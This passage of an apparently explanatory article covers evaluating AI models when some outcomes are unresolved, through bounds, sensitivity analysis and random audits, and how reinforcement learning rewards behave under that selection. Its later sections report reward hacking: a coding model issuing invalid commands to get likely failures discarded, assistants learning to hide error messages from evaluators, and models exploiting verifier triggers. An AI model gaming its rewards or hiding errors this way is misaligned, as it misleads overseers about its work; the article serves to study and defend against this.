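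A nearly identical model with only vague priors on the response rates gave 30.0%. A model that used the same two response rates for every topic gave 84.7%. The fit to the ratings couldn't have shown which model to trust. A model that assumed no difference between good and bad answers within a topic predicted left-out data nearly as well as the one with informative priors, but its estimate was off by 26 points, compared with 8 for the other model.

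Changing how strongly annoyance affects responses gave these errors, in percentage points:

| Maximum ratio of response rates, bad to good | Raw share of positive ratings | Weighted by topic | With informative priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (topic alone matters) | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

When response depended only on topic, outcomes were missing at random given topic, and weighting was almost exactly right. The priors made the estimates worse in that case because they corrected for a bias that didn't exist. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on whether response also depends on the outcome itself, which can't be determined from the ratings.

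A rough calculation shows how much the estimate depends on the priors. About 16.7% of answers got a rating and 26.2% of those ratings were positive, so 4.4% of all answers got a thumbs-up. If 7% of good answers get one, then 4.4/7, or 62%, of answers are good. If instead bad answers are 2.5 times as likely as good ones to get a rating, 47% are good. The model's estimate of 54.8% lies between these figures. The 62% estimate is so accurate because 7% was the average response rate for good answers in the simulation (the midpoint of 2% and 12%). An operator who guessed 14% would have estimated that 31% of answers were good.

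Morandi and Viswanathan also repeated the simulation 50 times with new response rates. The 95% interval contained the true figure every time, but it was typically about 40 points wide, and the estimate was too low in 45 of the 50 runs. Every run used the same answers and a prior centred on the simulation's own average for good answers, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when an operator's beliefs are wrong.

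The sorting step also introduced selection, because the researchers dropped the 49% of answers that the software couldn't place in any topic. They argued that such scattered cases can't support a reliable estimate. Dropping them is reasonable for comparing methods, and the methods ranked the same under a different software setting. But an operator who dropped these answers would learn nothing about how the chatbot handles unusual requests.

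For real use, the researchers suggest setting the priors from a dashboard's counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down. But those counts depend on both the quality of the answers and how often users rate good and bad ones. Suppose there are twice as many thumbs-down as thumbs-up. Bad answers must then be twice as likely as good ones to get a rating if half of all answers are good, and eight times as likely if 80% are good. As a shortcut, the researchers assume that half are good, which gives a ratio of two, but using that ratio to calculate the share of good answers returns the assumed 50%.

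They reply that the priors are wide enough to allow for a wrong guess. They consider true qualities from 30% to 70%, a range they call wider than is reasonable for any commercial product. But the deployed system that motivates the paper had 34% positive ratings and an estimated true quality of 83%. If that estimate is right, bad answers were about 9.5 times as likely as good ones to get a rating. Assuming a ratio of 2.5 would put the system's quality at 56%.

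Morandi and Viswanathan recommend checking the estimate against a small set of answers whose quality people have judged. If the set includes answers that users never rated, an operator can also use it to measure the response ratio instead of guessing.

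## How far can bounds and random audits take us?

An evaluator who doesn't trust any assumption about who responds can still work out the lowest and highest accuracy that the record allows. The economist Charles Manski has developed this approach since 1989. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives it by splitting the average into a part from resolved cases and a part from unresolved ones:

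$$E[Y] = E[Y \mid R=1]\,P(R=1) + E[Y \mid R=0]\,P(R=0)$$

The record supplies every term on the right except $E[Y \mid R=0]$, the accuracy on unresolved cases, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Putting in each extreme gives the *worst-case bounds*:

$$E[YR] \;\le\; E[Y] \;\le\; E[YR] + P(R=0)$$

In scenario B, 612 of the model's answers are known to be right and 310 are unresolved. Its accuracy is 61.2% if all 310 are wrong and 92.2% if all are right.

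The bounds are 31 points apart because 31% of the tasks are unresolved. They would be just as far apart with 100,000 tasks if the same share were unresolved. Unlike a confidence interval, which narrows as tasks accumulate, these bounds narrow only if a larger share of tasks resolves.

### When wide bounds settle a decision

Critics usually complain that such bounds are too wide to use. The statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar worst-case analysis for surveys in 1954, but by 1977 he had the same complaint about its results. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that worst-case bounds on a treatment's effect often include zero, in which case they don't show whether the treatment helps.

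Whether a 31-point range is too wide depends on the decision. A company that needs a model to be right at least 60% of the time can accept the model in scenario B, and one that needs 95% can reject it, whatever happened on the unresolved tasks. If the requirement is between 61.2% and 92.2%, the company can't tell from the bounds whether the model qualifies.

We can tell which of two prediction rules makes fewer errors even when the bounds on their error rates mostly overlap. Suppose a bank has two rules for predicting which of 1,000 loan applicants would default, and knows the outcome for 600. The old rule gets 200 of those wrong and the new one gets 120 wrong. The old rule's overall error rate could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, and the new rule's from 12% to 52%. But if the rules disagree on only 50 of the 400 applicants with unknown outcomes, they are right or wrong together on the other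 350. The new rule makes 80 fewer errors on the known outcomes, so even if the old rule is right about all 50, the new one still makes 30 fewer errors overall.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, turn this idea into a general test for algorithms that affect two groups of people. They fill in each missing outcome with the existing algorithm's prediction, which is the assumption most favorable to that algorithm. If an alternative can still lower the error rate in both groups, without widening the gap in how often each group gets a given decision, then a single alternative does so whatever the missing outcomes are, and they show how to construct it.

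The proof covers yes-or-no outcomes, and it requires that every kind of case sometimes resolves yes and sometimes resolves no. Liu and colleagues have not yet applied the test to real data.

When the bounds don't settle a decision, Manski favours *minimax regret*, which means choosing the action whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. Suppose the model in scenario B is worth using if its accuracy exceeds 75%, and the gain or loss from using it is proportional to the distance from 75%. Using the model could fall short of the best choice by up to 13.8 points (if accuracy is 61.2%), and rejecting it could fall short by up to 17.2 points (if accuracy is 92.2%). A company following minimax regret would therefore use the model. A company that wanted to avoid any risk of loss would reject it on the same evidence.

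### Adding assumptions one at a time

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each added assumption narrows the bounds. In the table for scenario B, each row keeps the assumptions above it:

| Assumption added | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2% | 92.2% |
| Unresolved easy answers are right as often as resolved ones (90%) | 67.5% | 91.5% |
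| Unresolved hard answers are right no more often than resolved ones (75%) | 67.5% | 85.5% |
| A correct hard answer is at most four times as likely to resolve as a wrong one | 75.9% | 85.5% |
| Right and wrong hard answers are equally likely to resolve | 85.5% | 85.5% |

The last row assumes that outcomes are missing at random given difficulty. It gives a single number and is the only row that excludes the true 78%. Stronger assumptions give stronger but less credible conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". He thinks "missing at random" is rarely credible unless the investigator randomised whose outcomes would be known.

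Bounds from several sources can also narrow one another. In Manski's example, the records of three doctors put patients' chance of survival at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If their patients are alike and the treatment is the same, the true chance must lie in all three ranges, which leaves 50–60%. The gain can be much smaller. In scenario B, the records of the two reviewers who were randomly assigned hard tasks give ranges of 18–92% and 12–98%. These overlap at 18–92%, only 6 points narrower than the 15–95% from their combined record.

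### How bad would the unresolved cases have to be?

A *sensitivity analysis* varies an assumption about the missing outcomes and tracks how the answer changes. If the model got a share $p$ of the unresolved tasks right, its accuracy in scenario B is

$$0.612 + 0.31\,p$$

The *tipping point* is the value at which a conclusion changes. For accuracy to reach 75%, $p$ must be at least (0.75 − 0.612)/0.31, or 44.5%, which is 138 of the 310 unresolved tasks. So accuracy is at least 75% unless the unresolved answers are correct less than about half as often as the resolved ones, 88.7% of which are correct.

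*Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* explains that this is the same calculation as for bounds, run backwards. The evaluator doesn't have to choose a value for $p$ in advance, but somebody still has to judge whether values beyond the tipping point are plausible, and resolved cases can be a poor guide to that. The tipping point for 80% accuracy is 60.6%. The true figure for the unresolved tasks is 54.2%, so it would be wrong to conclude that accuracy exceeds 80%, even though the tipping point looks safely below 88.7%.

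Breaking the cases down by difficulty makes the judgment easier. If 90% of the unresolved easy answers are right, accuracy reaches 75% as long as at least 75 of the 240 unresolved hard answers (31%) are right. People who know the tasks can probably judge the hard answers alone better than a mixture of easy and hard ones.

Medical researchers use tipping points for patients who leave a trial. *Clinical effectiveness of a digitally delivered balance program for older adults* found a 36% lower rate of falls among people who took the programme, counting only those who completed the study. When the researchers assigned the worst outcomes to the 56 people who had dropped out of the programme, it seemed to nearly triple the rate instead. But a count of falls has no natural maximum, so the worst case depends on the number the researchers choose. The tipping point was more useful. The benefit stayed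 statistically significant unless the dropouts had averaged at least two falls each, compared with 0.6 for participants who stayed. People may leave a balance programme because they are frail, but a rate more than three times as high would be a large difference.

*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) applies sensitivity analysis to selective labels. It lets the outcome rate among unselected people differ from the rate among selected people with the same recorded features by at most a factor that the researcher chooses. A factor of 1 means that outcomes are missing at random, and removing the limit gives Manski's bounds.

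Their data cover 372,346 applications for personal loans at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. About a third of the applicants received a loan, and only for them did the bank learn who defaulted within five months. The researchers built a risk score from funded loans and measured its mean squared error as 0.143. If applicants without a loan would default up to twice as often as similar applicants with one, the error for all applicants lies between 0.138 and 0.182. (Only 2% of funded loans defaulted, and on loans with that default rate, giving everyone a 2% risk would have an error of about 0.02. The example is therefore better evidence about the method than about the score.)

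The score was less accurate for applicants with below-median income, with an error of 0.169 compared with 0.136 for the rest. This gap persists across all applicants unless those without a loan would default at least 1.69 times as often as similar people with one.

Both results assume that applicants without a loan are never safer than similar applicants with one. But some applicants turn down the bank's offer, perhaps because a competitor offered them better terms, and those applicants may well be safer. Allowing for that would widen the bounds and could lower the tipping point.

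The choice of factor also affects individual applicants. If the bank lends only to the third of applicants with the lowest predicted risk, switching from the ordinary score to one that allows for a doubled default rate would change the decision on 10.1% of applications.

Finding some of the missing outcomes can do more than reanalysis. *Reduced All-Cause Mortality in the ETHOS Trial of Budesonide/Glycopyrrolate/Formoterol* compared a three-drug treatment for chronic lung disease with a two-drug one. In the original data, the survival benefit would have lost statistical significance if patients' risk of death had risen six- to sevenfold after they left the three-drug treatment. After the researchers tracked down more patients, it would have taken a rise of more than 200-fold. One-year outcomes were still unknown for ten patients on three drugs and five on two. The benefit would have remained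 significant even if eight of those ten had died and all five had lived.

### Auditing a random sample

Resolving every case is often too expensive, but a random sample can represent the rest. In 1946, Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed doing this for surveys by mailing a cheap questionnaire to everyone in the sample, then sending interviewers to a random selection of the people who didn't answer (Hansen and Hurwitz, 2004, *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys*, a reprinted excerpt from the 1946 paper).

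For the 1,000 tasks, this means leaving the 690 resolved tasks as they are and paying experts to settle 60 of the other 310, chosen at random. Suppose they find 33 correct answers, or 55%. The estimated accuracy is

$$\frac{612 + 310 \times \frac{33}{60}}{1{,}000} = \frac{612 + 170.5}{1{,}000} = 78.3\%$$

The standard error of the 55% estimate is $\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45 / 60}$, or 6.4 points. The unresolved tasks are 31% of the total, so this adds 0.31 × 6.4 = 2.0 points of standard error to the overall estimate, for a 95% margin of about 4 points. The 60 audited tasks are a sizeable part of the 310, and their outcomes are now known, which reduces the margin to about 3.5 points.

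This is inverse-probability weighting with a known probability. Each audited task had a 60/310 chance of selection, so it counts for about 5.2 tasks. The evaluator doesn't need to know why the 310 tasks stayed open, because the auditor's random choice is unrelated to whether an answer is right. Using the existing record also saves work, since an evaluator who ignored it and sampled at random from all 1,000 tasks would need about 350 checks, instead of 60, for the same precision.

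Choosing the audited tasks at random is essential. After the audit, the evaluator knows that 645 answers are right and 105 are wrong, so the worst-case bounds are still 64.5% and 89.5%. If the experts had picked 60 tasks that looked quick to settle and found the same 33 correct answers, the evaluator would have only those bounds. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between what the labels alone establish and what random sampling adds.

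An interval of 78.3% plus or minus 3.5 points still includes 75%. Auditing 100 tasks instead of 60 would cut the margin to about 2.5 points, which would probably be enough to show that accuracy is above 75%.

### Which cases should auditors check?

Auditors can divide the cases into groups and sample each group at a different rate, provided the estimate weights each group by its true size. If $N_h$ is the number of unresolved cases in group $h$, $S_h$ the standard deviation of their outcomes and $c_h$ the cost of an audit, the most precise estimate for a given budget comes from making the number of audits proportional to

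$$\frac{N_h S_h}{\sqrt{c_h}}$$

*TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) gives a rule for dividing audits among groups. Larger and less predictable groups get more audits, and a group that costs four times as much per case gets half as many as it otherwise would. The rule extends one that Jerzy Neyman published in 1934 for groups with equal costs.

Suppose experts have 200 hours, and settling an easy task takes one hour and a hard one four. The 70 unresolved easy tasks have a standard deviation of 0.30 and the 240 hard ones 0.50, so the rule gives weights of 21/1 = 21 and 120/2 = 60. The 200 hours then cover about 16 easy tasks and 46 hard ones.

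| Easy tasks audited | Hard tasks audited | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 46 | 3.2 |
| 40 | 40 | 3.4 |
| 68 | 33 | 3.8 |

Each row uses 200 hours. The margin changes little near the best split, so a rough guess at the standard deviations is good enough. Auditing no easy tasks would be worse, because 7% of all tasks would then have no audit evidence.

Choi and colleagues grouped a model's answers by its stated confidence, then sampled from each group for audit. Using 8,000 benchmark questions with an answer key, they simulated audits of 200 answers from GPT-5.5, whose true accuracy was 80.5%. Sampling each group in proportion to its size gave a typical error of 2.5 points. Taking equal numbers from each group gave 4.6 points, because too many audits went to small groups. A plain random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, so proportional sampling helped only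 slightly, and equal sampling was worse than not grouping the answers at all. The confidence levels didn't need to be accurate, since they were only used to sort the answers.

They also tested whether auditors should measure an AI judge's error rates and then let the judge grade the rest. Even without counting the judge's time, this would reduce the number of human labels needed for only six of 56 pairings of a judge with another model, and for none on a second benchmark with images. Prediction-powered inference may need fewer human labels because, unlike the method they tested, it uses them as direct evidence of the model's accuracy.

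Auditors usually have to estimate the standard deviations as they go, and early estimates can be misleading. There is a 59% chance that the first five easy answers they check are all correct. A rule that relied on those five results alone would set the standard deviation to zero and stop auditing easy tasks. Morikawa and colleagues avoid this by randomly drawing a plausible standard deviation for each group before each audit, with a wider spread for groups that have had few audits. In their test on a dataset of online comments, this gave a mean squared error 7% to 14% lower than equal allocation. Rules based directly on early estimates sometimes did more than ten times worse. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) reports a related failure when human labels were allocated using an automatic judge's scores: one group got too few labels although its outcomes were still very uncertain.

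### When the audit fails too

Some audits end without an answer, and those cases are unlikely to be random. *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey* (Smith, 2006) describes an American survey on family life that got answers from 64% of its sample, then followed up some of the others more intensively. Only 40% of those followed up answered, so about a fifth of the original sample was still unrepresented. In the General Social Survey itself, people who answered only in the follow-up were more likely to have degrees, high incomes and full-time jobs. That is a good reason to follow people up, but those who never answer may differ from those who answer in the follow-up.

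Suppose the experts who audit the 60 tasks confirm 27 of the 33 correct answers and refute 15 of the 27 wrong ones, but can't settle the other 18. Counting only the settled audits gives 27/42, or 64%, and an overall accuracy of 81.1%. This estimate has the same selection bias as in scenario B, but milder. If the evaluator assumes nothing about the 18, they can conclude only that between 45% and 75% of the unresolved answers are right, so overall accuracy is between 75.2% and 84.5%, plus a margin for chance. The audit has cut the width of the bounds from 31 points to about 9, which is 30% of the original width, because 30% of the audits failed.

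Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel (2018), in *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*, discuss how the US Census Bureau might follow up businesses that don't respond. Their adjustments for businesses that also ignore the follow-up assume that the answers are missing at random. If a business outside the follow-up sample answers late, an unbiased estimate would leave that answer out, because the sampled businesses already represent that business. Survey managers find this "extremely distasteful", so the researchers include late answers and accept some bias. They limit the bias by drawing the follow-up sample late, when few such answers are still to come. An evaluator faces the same choice when an unaudited task resolves by itself after the audit has begun.

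No audit can show whether the coma patients would have recovered if doctors hadn't withdrawn life support, or what the jailed defendants would have done if released. A bank can lend to a random few of the applicants it would normally reject, but it won't learn whether those it rejected last year would have repaid. If 50 of the 310 tasks can never be settled, the bounds on the final answer will be 5 points apart even if the experts settle all the others.

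An expensive judgment can also be wrong. Suppose the experts accept a fifth of the wrong answers they see and never reject a right one. Of the 310 unresolved tasks, they would accept the 168 right answers and about 28 wrong ones, for an estimated accuracy of 80.8%. Auditing all 310 would not remove this error of 2.8 points. If the evaluator knows that experts accept a share $s$ of right answers and a share $\alpha$ of wrong ones, then an acceptance rate of $q$ implies that the share of right answers is

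$$\frac{q - \alpha}{s - \alpha}$$

Here that is (0.634 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or 54.2%, which is correct. Choi and colleagues use this formula for AI judges and extend their method to human reviewers who make mistakes. But measuring $s$ and $\alpha$ requires cases whose true answers are already certain. Those cases may be easier to judge than the unresolved ones, which would make the experts seem more reliable than they are.

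## What does an AI model learn when only resolved cases are rewarded?

So far, the way an evaluator counts answers has not affected the answers themselves. In *reinforcement learning* it does, because a developer has a model attempt many tasks, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more common. If scores depend on which attempts resolve, the model can raise its score by getting more tasks right or by changing which attempts resolve.

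Suppose a developer tests two versions of a model, which researchers call *policies*, on the same 100 tasks. Policy P gets 80 right, and 75% of both its right and wrong answers resolve. Policy Q gets 70 right, but 90% of its right answers resolve and only 10% of its wrong ones do.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 70 |
| Resolved as right | 60 | 63 |
| Resolved as wrong | 15 | 3 |
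| Unresolved | 25 | 34 |
| Score if unresolved tasks are dropped | 80% | 95% |
| Score if unresolved tasks count as failures | 60% | 63% |

P is better by ten tasks, but both scoring rules prefer Q, so training under either rule would favour Q's behaviour over P's.

The rules fail for different reasons. If the developer drops unresolved tasks, the recorded odds of success are again the true odds multiplied by the resolution rate for right answers divided by the rate for wrong ones, here 4 × 1 = 4 for P and 7/3 × 9 = 21 for Q. A policy can raise these odds by making its errors harder to detect. If only 15% of P's wrong answers resolved, its recorded success rate would reach 95% without it getting any more answers right. If unresolved tasks count as failures, the score is the policy's accuracy times the chance that a right answer resolves. Hiding an error then gains nothing, but the score still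 favours answers that are easy to confirm.

Changing the fixed score for unresolved tasks doesn't solve the problem. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an unresolved one $v$, P totals $60 + 25v$ and Q totals $63 + 34v$. P scores higher than Q only if $v$ is below −1/3, so an unresolved answer has to score lower than a wrong one. But at $v = -0.5$, a third policy that gets only 50 tasks right and leaves none unresolved would beat them both.

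Weights that were correct before training can also become wrong during it. A developer who measured P's 75% resolution rate and used it to weight Q's right answers would put Q at 63/0.75 = 84%.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes this happening in a commercial product. The company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. Composer works by issuing commands, for example to read a file, and Cursor originally discarded attempts that contained an invalid command. Composer learned to issue an invalid command on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded attempt could never lower its score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. That works because an invalid command is a failure, but the same rule would wrongly penalize 20 of P's 25 unresolved answers, which are right.

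Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in production because real users notice bad work, although users can't object to problems they don't notice.

Training can also make a model answer questions it would previously have left unanswered. If "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, guessing can only raise the model's score. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, compared models on factual questions. DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unattempted, while DeepSeek-R1, which had much more reinforcement learning, left 81. On the questions both attempted, V3's accuracy was 27.5% and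 R1's was 34.6%, but R1's accuracy was only modest on the questions that it alone attempted. Scoring each model only on the questions it attempted would therefore test the two models on different sets of questions.

Either reinforcement learning or supervised training could cause the extra attempts. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model left 2,492 questions unattempted before supervised training on R1's worked answers and 76 afterward. The corresponding model trained with reinforcement learning left 63.

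### When evaluators see only part of the work

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the main model to score well on the reward model. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the people see only part of what the model did. In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. If the log contains no message about the installation, the evaluator doesn't know whether the assistant never tried to install the software or tried, failed and hid the error.

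Suppose a successful installation is worth 2, a failure with a visible error −1, a hidden failure −2 and no attempt 0. Half of all attempts fail. When the log is empty, the evaluator assigns a 10% chance to a hidden failure and a 90% chance to no attempt, so it values the empty log at −0.2.

| What the assistant does | True average value | Value as the evaluator sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, and shows any errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
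| Tries, and hides any errors | 0 | 0.9 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.2 |

Training on this evaluator's choices teaches the assistant to hide errors. In this example, honesty scores higher only if the evaluator suspects a hidden failure more than half the time.

An evaluator that is too suspicious causes a different problem. In another example from the paper, a successful installation leaves an empty log by default. If the evaluator tends to assume that an empty log means the assistant didn't attempt the installation, the assistant learns to print long logs that nobody wants to read.

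Lang and colleagues call the first problem *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*. They prove that at least one of them occurs whenever training on partial views leads to a policy that is not truly the best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best to the evaluator. Let $J$ be a policy's true average value, $E^+$ the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates it and $E^-$ the average amount by which the evaluator underestimates it. The value that training maximises is

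$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-$$

The trained policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than the best policy but a lower $J$. So either its $E^+$ is larger, which is deceptive inflation, or its $E^-$ is smaller, which is overjustification. In the table, hiding errors lowers $J$ by 0.5 and raises $E^+$ by 0.9.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, evaluators whose choices follow a simple formula, and a fixed relationship between what happened and what the evaluators see. Lang and colleagues consider their model of the evaluator optimistic and expect real problems to be at least as bad.

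Knowing exactly what evaluators believe doesn't always help. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error, so evaluators' comparisons can't show how much they would mind the hiding. In Lang and colleagues' four small simulated settings, ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback did not determine which policy was best.

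*RLHS* (2025) argues that the same problem arises whenever evaluators are uncertain, including about the future, and proposes simulating an answer's consequences before people judge it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes an experiment in which people watching a video thought a robot hand was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. The paper proposes treating their approval as approval of what they believed they saw, but finds that this can still leave some ambiguity about what they want.

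### Silence is not dislike

Few users rate a chatbot's answers, but many copy text from them, and a company can record this at no extra cost. A copied answer was probably useful, but if the user copied nothing, the answer may have been bad, or the user may have liked it and moved on.

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes ImplicitRM, a method for training reward models on such data. It divides answers into four groups, according to whether the user liked the answer and whether the user was disposed to act, and users copy answers only in the group where both are true.

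Suppose users like every right answer and dislike every wrong one across the 1,000 tasks. Also suppose they are inclined to copy the answer on half of the easy tasks and a tenth of the hard ones.

| Group | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Copied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked, disposed to copy | 315 | 15 | Yes |
| Disliked, disposed to copy | 35 | 15 | No |
| Liked, not disposed to copy | 315 | 135 | No |
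| Disliked, not disposed to copy | 35 | 135 | No |

Users copy 330 of the 1,000 answers and leave the other 670, though they liked 450 of those. A reward model that counted every uncopied answer as disliked would estimate the chance that a user likes an answer at 45% for easy tasks and 5% for hard ones, when the true figures are 90% and 50%. It would teach the main model to favour the kind of answer people paste elsewhere.

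ImplicitRM instead counts each uncopied answer as partly liked. Let $m$ be the estimated chance that the user likes an answer and $t$ the estimated chance that the user is disposed to act. The chance that an uncopied answer was liked anyway is

$$w = \frac{m(1-t)}{1-mt}$$

This is 82% for easy tasks and 47% for hard ones. For copied answers, $w$ is 1. The reward model then learns $m$ by minimising

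$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[w_i\log m(X_i) + (1-w_i)\log\big(1-m(X_i)\big)\Big]$$

A second model learns $t$ in the same way, and training alternates between updating the two models and recalculating the group probabilities.

Wang and colleagues prove that this objective is unbiased if the group probabilities are right. That condition is hard to meet, because the copy rate determines only the product $mt$. Users copy 45% of easy answers, which fits a 90% chance of liking and a 50% chance of acting, but fits 50% and 90% equally well. With the second pair, $w$ is 9% for uncopied answers, and the average of $w$ over all easy answers is 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.09 = 50%, so the objective reproduces the wrong estimate. Swapping $m$ and $t$ everywhere leaves the method's equations unchanged, so liking and acting can be separated only by something outside those equations, such as the form of the two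 models or their starting values.

The method nevertheless did well in tests on three datasets. The table gives each reward model's $R^2$ against the true labels.

| Dataset | Silence treated as dislike | Inverse-probability weighting | Best rival method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

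Weighting did badly here because Wang and colleagues had to combine it with treating silence as dislike, so this result is not evidence against weighting where the recorded outcomes are genuine. It is fairer to compare ImplicitRM with its best rival, over which it shows a small but consistent gain. On a safety test, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.93 when trained with ImplicitRM's reward model, 0.91 with the best rival's and 0.84 with one that counted silence as dislike.

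The researchers simulated the copying in these experiments, using datasets of explicit ratings. By their description, the chance of copying an answer depended only on whether it was good, and they hid or revealed good answers at random to reach a chosen copy rate. A good answer was therefore equally likely to produce feedback whatever its topic or style. But the paper is motivated by the idea that people copy factual answers far more than conversational ones, so the simulation leaves out much of the selection that the method is meant to correct.

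### Accepted errors and audits

For mathematics and programming, developers often replace human feedback with a verifier, which might check the final answer against a known solution or run a program on tests. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The verifier scores nearly every attempt, though it scores some incorrectly.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse a verifier that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. If $p$ is the share of answers it accepts and $q$ is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, true accuracy is $p(1-q)$. If training raises $p$ from 60% to 90% and $q$ from 10% to 50%, the reward rises by half, but accuracy falls from 54% to 45%.

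Whether $q$ grows depends on how the model generalises from each update. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in which to change the model's parameters to make right answers, accepted errors and rejected answers more likely. In an idealised version of training with tiny, exact steps, $q$ grows if and only if

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

The first term is positive if the changes that make right answers more likely than rejected ones also make accepted errors more likely than right answers. For example, practice at passing tests might mostly help a model write code that passes tests without being correct. The second term is never negative, and it grows with $q$ if the directions stay the same. A model that produces more accepted errors therefore gets more rewards for them, which can lead it to produce still more.

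Moya and colleagues prove that the training record alone can't show whether a verifier has accepted wrong answers, even if the record includes every task, answer, verdict and parameter. Suppose a verifier accepts all 780 right answers among 1,000 tasks and 110 of the 220 wrong ones. It would give the same verdicts if all 890 accepted answers were right. The truth about those answers never enters the training process, so the record is the same in both cases. Any test that uses only the record would therefore report accepted errors just as often when there are none.

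So no automatic rule using only this record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking the suppression of right answers. Suppose the verifier accepts two kinds of program, one that solves the general problem and one that lists the outputs for the tests. A rule that suppresses the second kind is correct here. But if the second kind were the right one, the record would be the same and the rule would suppress right answers.

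A programmer reading the code would know which kind is right, but only from knowledge that isn't in the verdicts. The result rules out a guarantee that covers every possibility, but it still allows a good guess based on what the task requires.

An audit supplies the missing information by establishing whether an accepted answer is actually right. Moya and colleagues use audits to adjust training:

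1. Audit some of the accepted answers and mark the errors.
2. Find the parameter change that makes the marked errors less likely.
3. Remove any part of that change that would affect the overall acceptance rate.
4. Add what remains to the ordinary training update.

The third step matters because right answers and accepted errors together make up all accepted answers. If the correction makes accepted errors less likely without changing the total probability of an accepted answer, it must make right answers more likely by the same amount.

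In one test, researchers trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint in which only those two digits were right, so copying the hint produced a wrong answer that the verifier accepted.

| Training | Right answers on new prompts |
|---|---|
| Verifier only | 2.2% |
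| Verifier, plus audits of a quarter of accepted answers | 95.2% |
| Verifier, plus audits of all accepted answers | 97.2% |

Without audits, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, so its verdicts made the worst model look nearly perfect.

The experiment was favourable to auditing because errors from copying the hint all resemble one another, so correcting some corrects the rest. The theory assumes that the audits cover every accepted error the model might produce, and that the correction is strong enough to outweigh the effect of the reward. A model that found many unrelated ways to get wrong answers past its verifier would need more audits. The model also started from examples with as many accepted errors as right answers. In a simpler simulation, accuracy fell from the start when half of accepted answers were wrong, but rose when only a tenth were.

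The assumption that the verifier never rejects a right answer often fails too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were right, mostly rejected because they differed from the reference in language, format or notation. Auditing only accepted answers would miss these errors.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than the rate. Random errors mostly slow learning down. In theory, if a verifier accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of right ones at random, the training signal shrinks by a factor of $1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$. When researchers reversed the verdicts on 40% of questions, which should leave a fifth of the signal, a Qwen model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without errors. (A Llama model collapsed at 30%.)

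Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more harmful. In one experiment, the verifier wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. In another, an AI judge tended to approve answers with openings that suggested reasoning would follow. After training, 94% of the model's outputs were the phrase "Thought Process:".

A verifier's error rate before training may therefore reveal little about its later errors. The evidence is partly indirect. One AI verifier caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong one's, though that test didn't involve training against the verifier.

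The number of trusted checks a developer needs seems to vary greatly. In the experiments with trigger words, preventing collapse required replacing the faulty verifier with a correct one at every second training step, and even then the model kept using the trigger. In another study, models learned from their own majority votes. Providing correct labels for 20% of problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose problems at random. An audit that estimates accuracy has to sample cases at random, but checking the cases most likely to mislead the model may be more useful for steering training.

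### Learning only from detected failures

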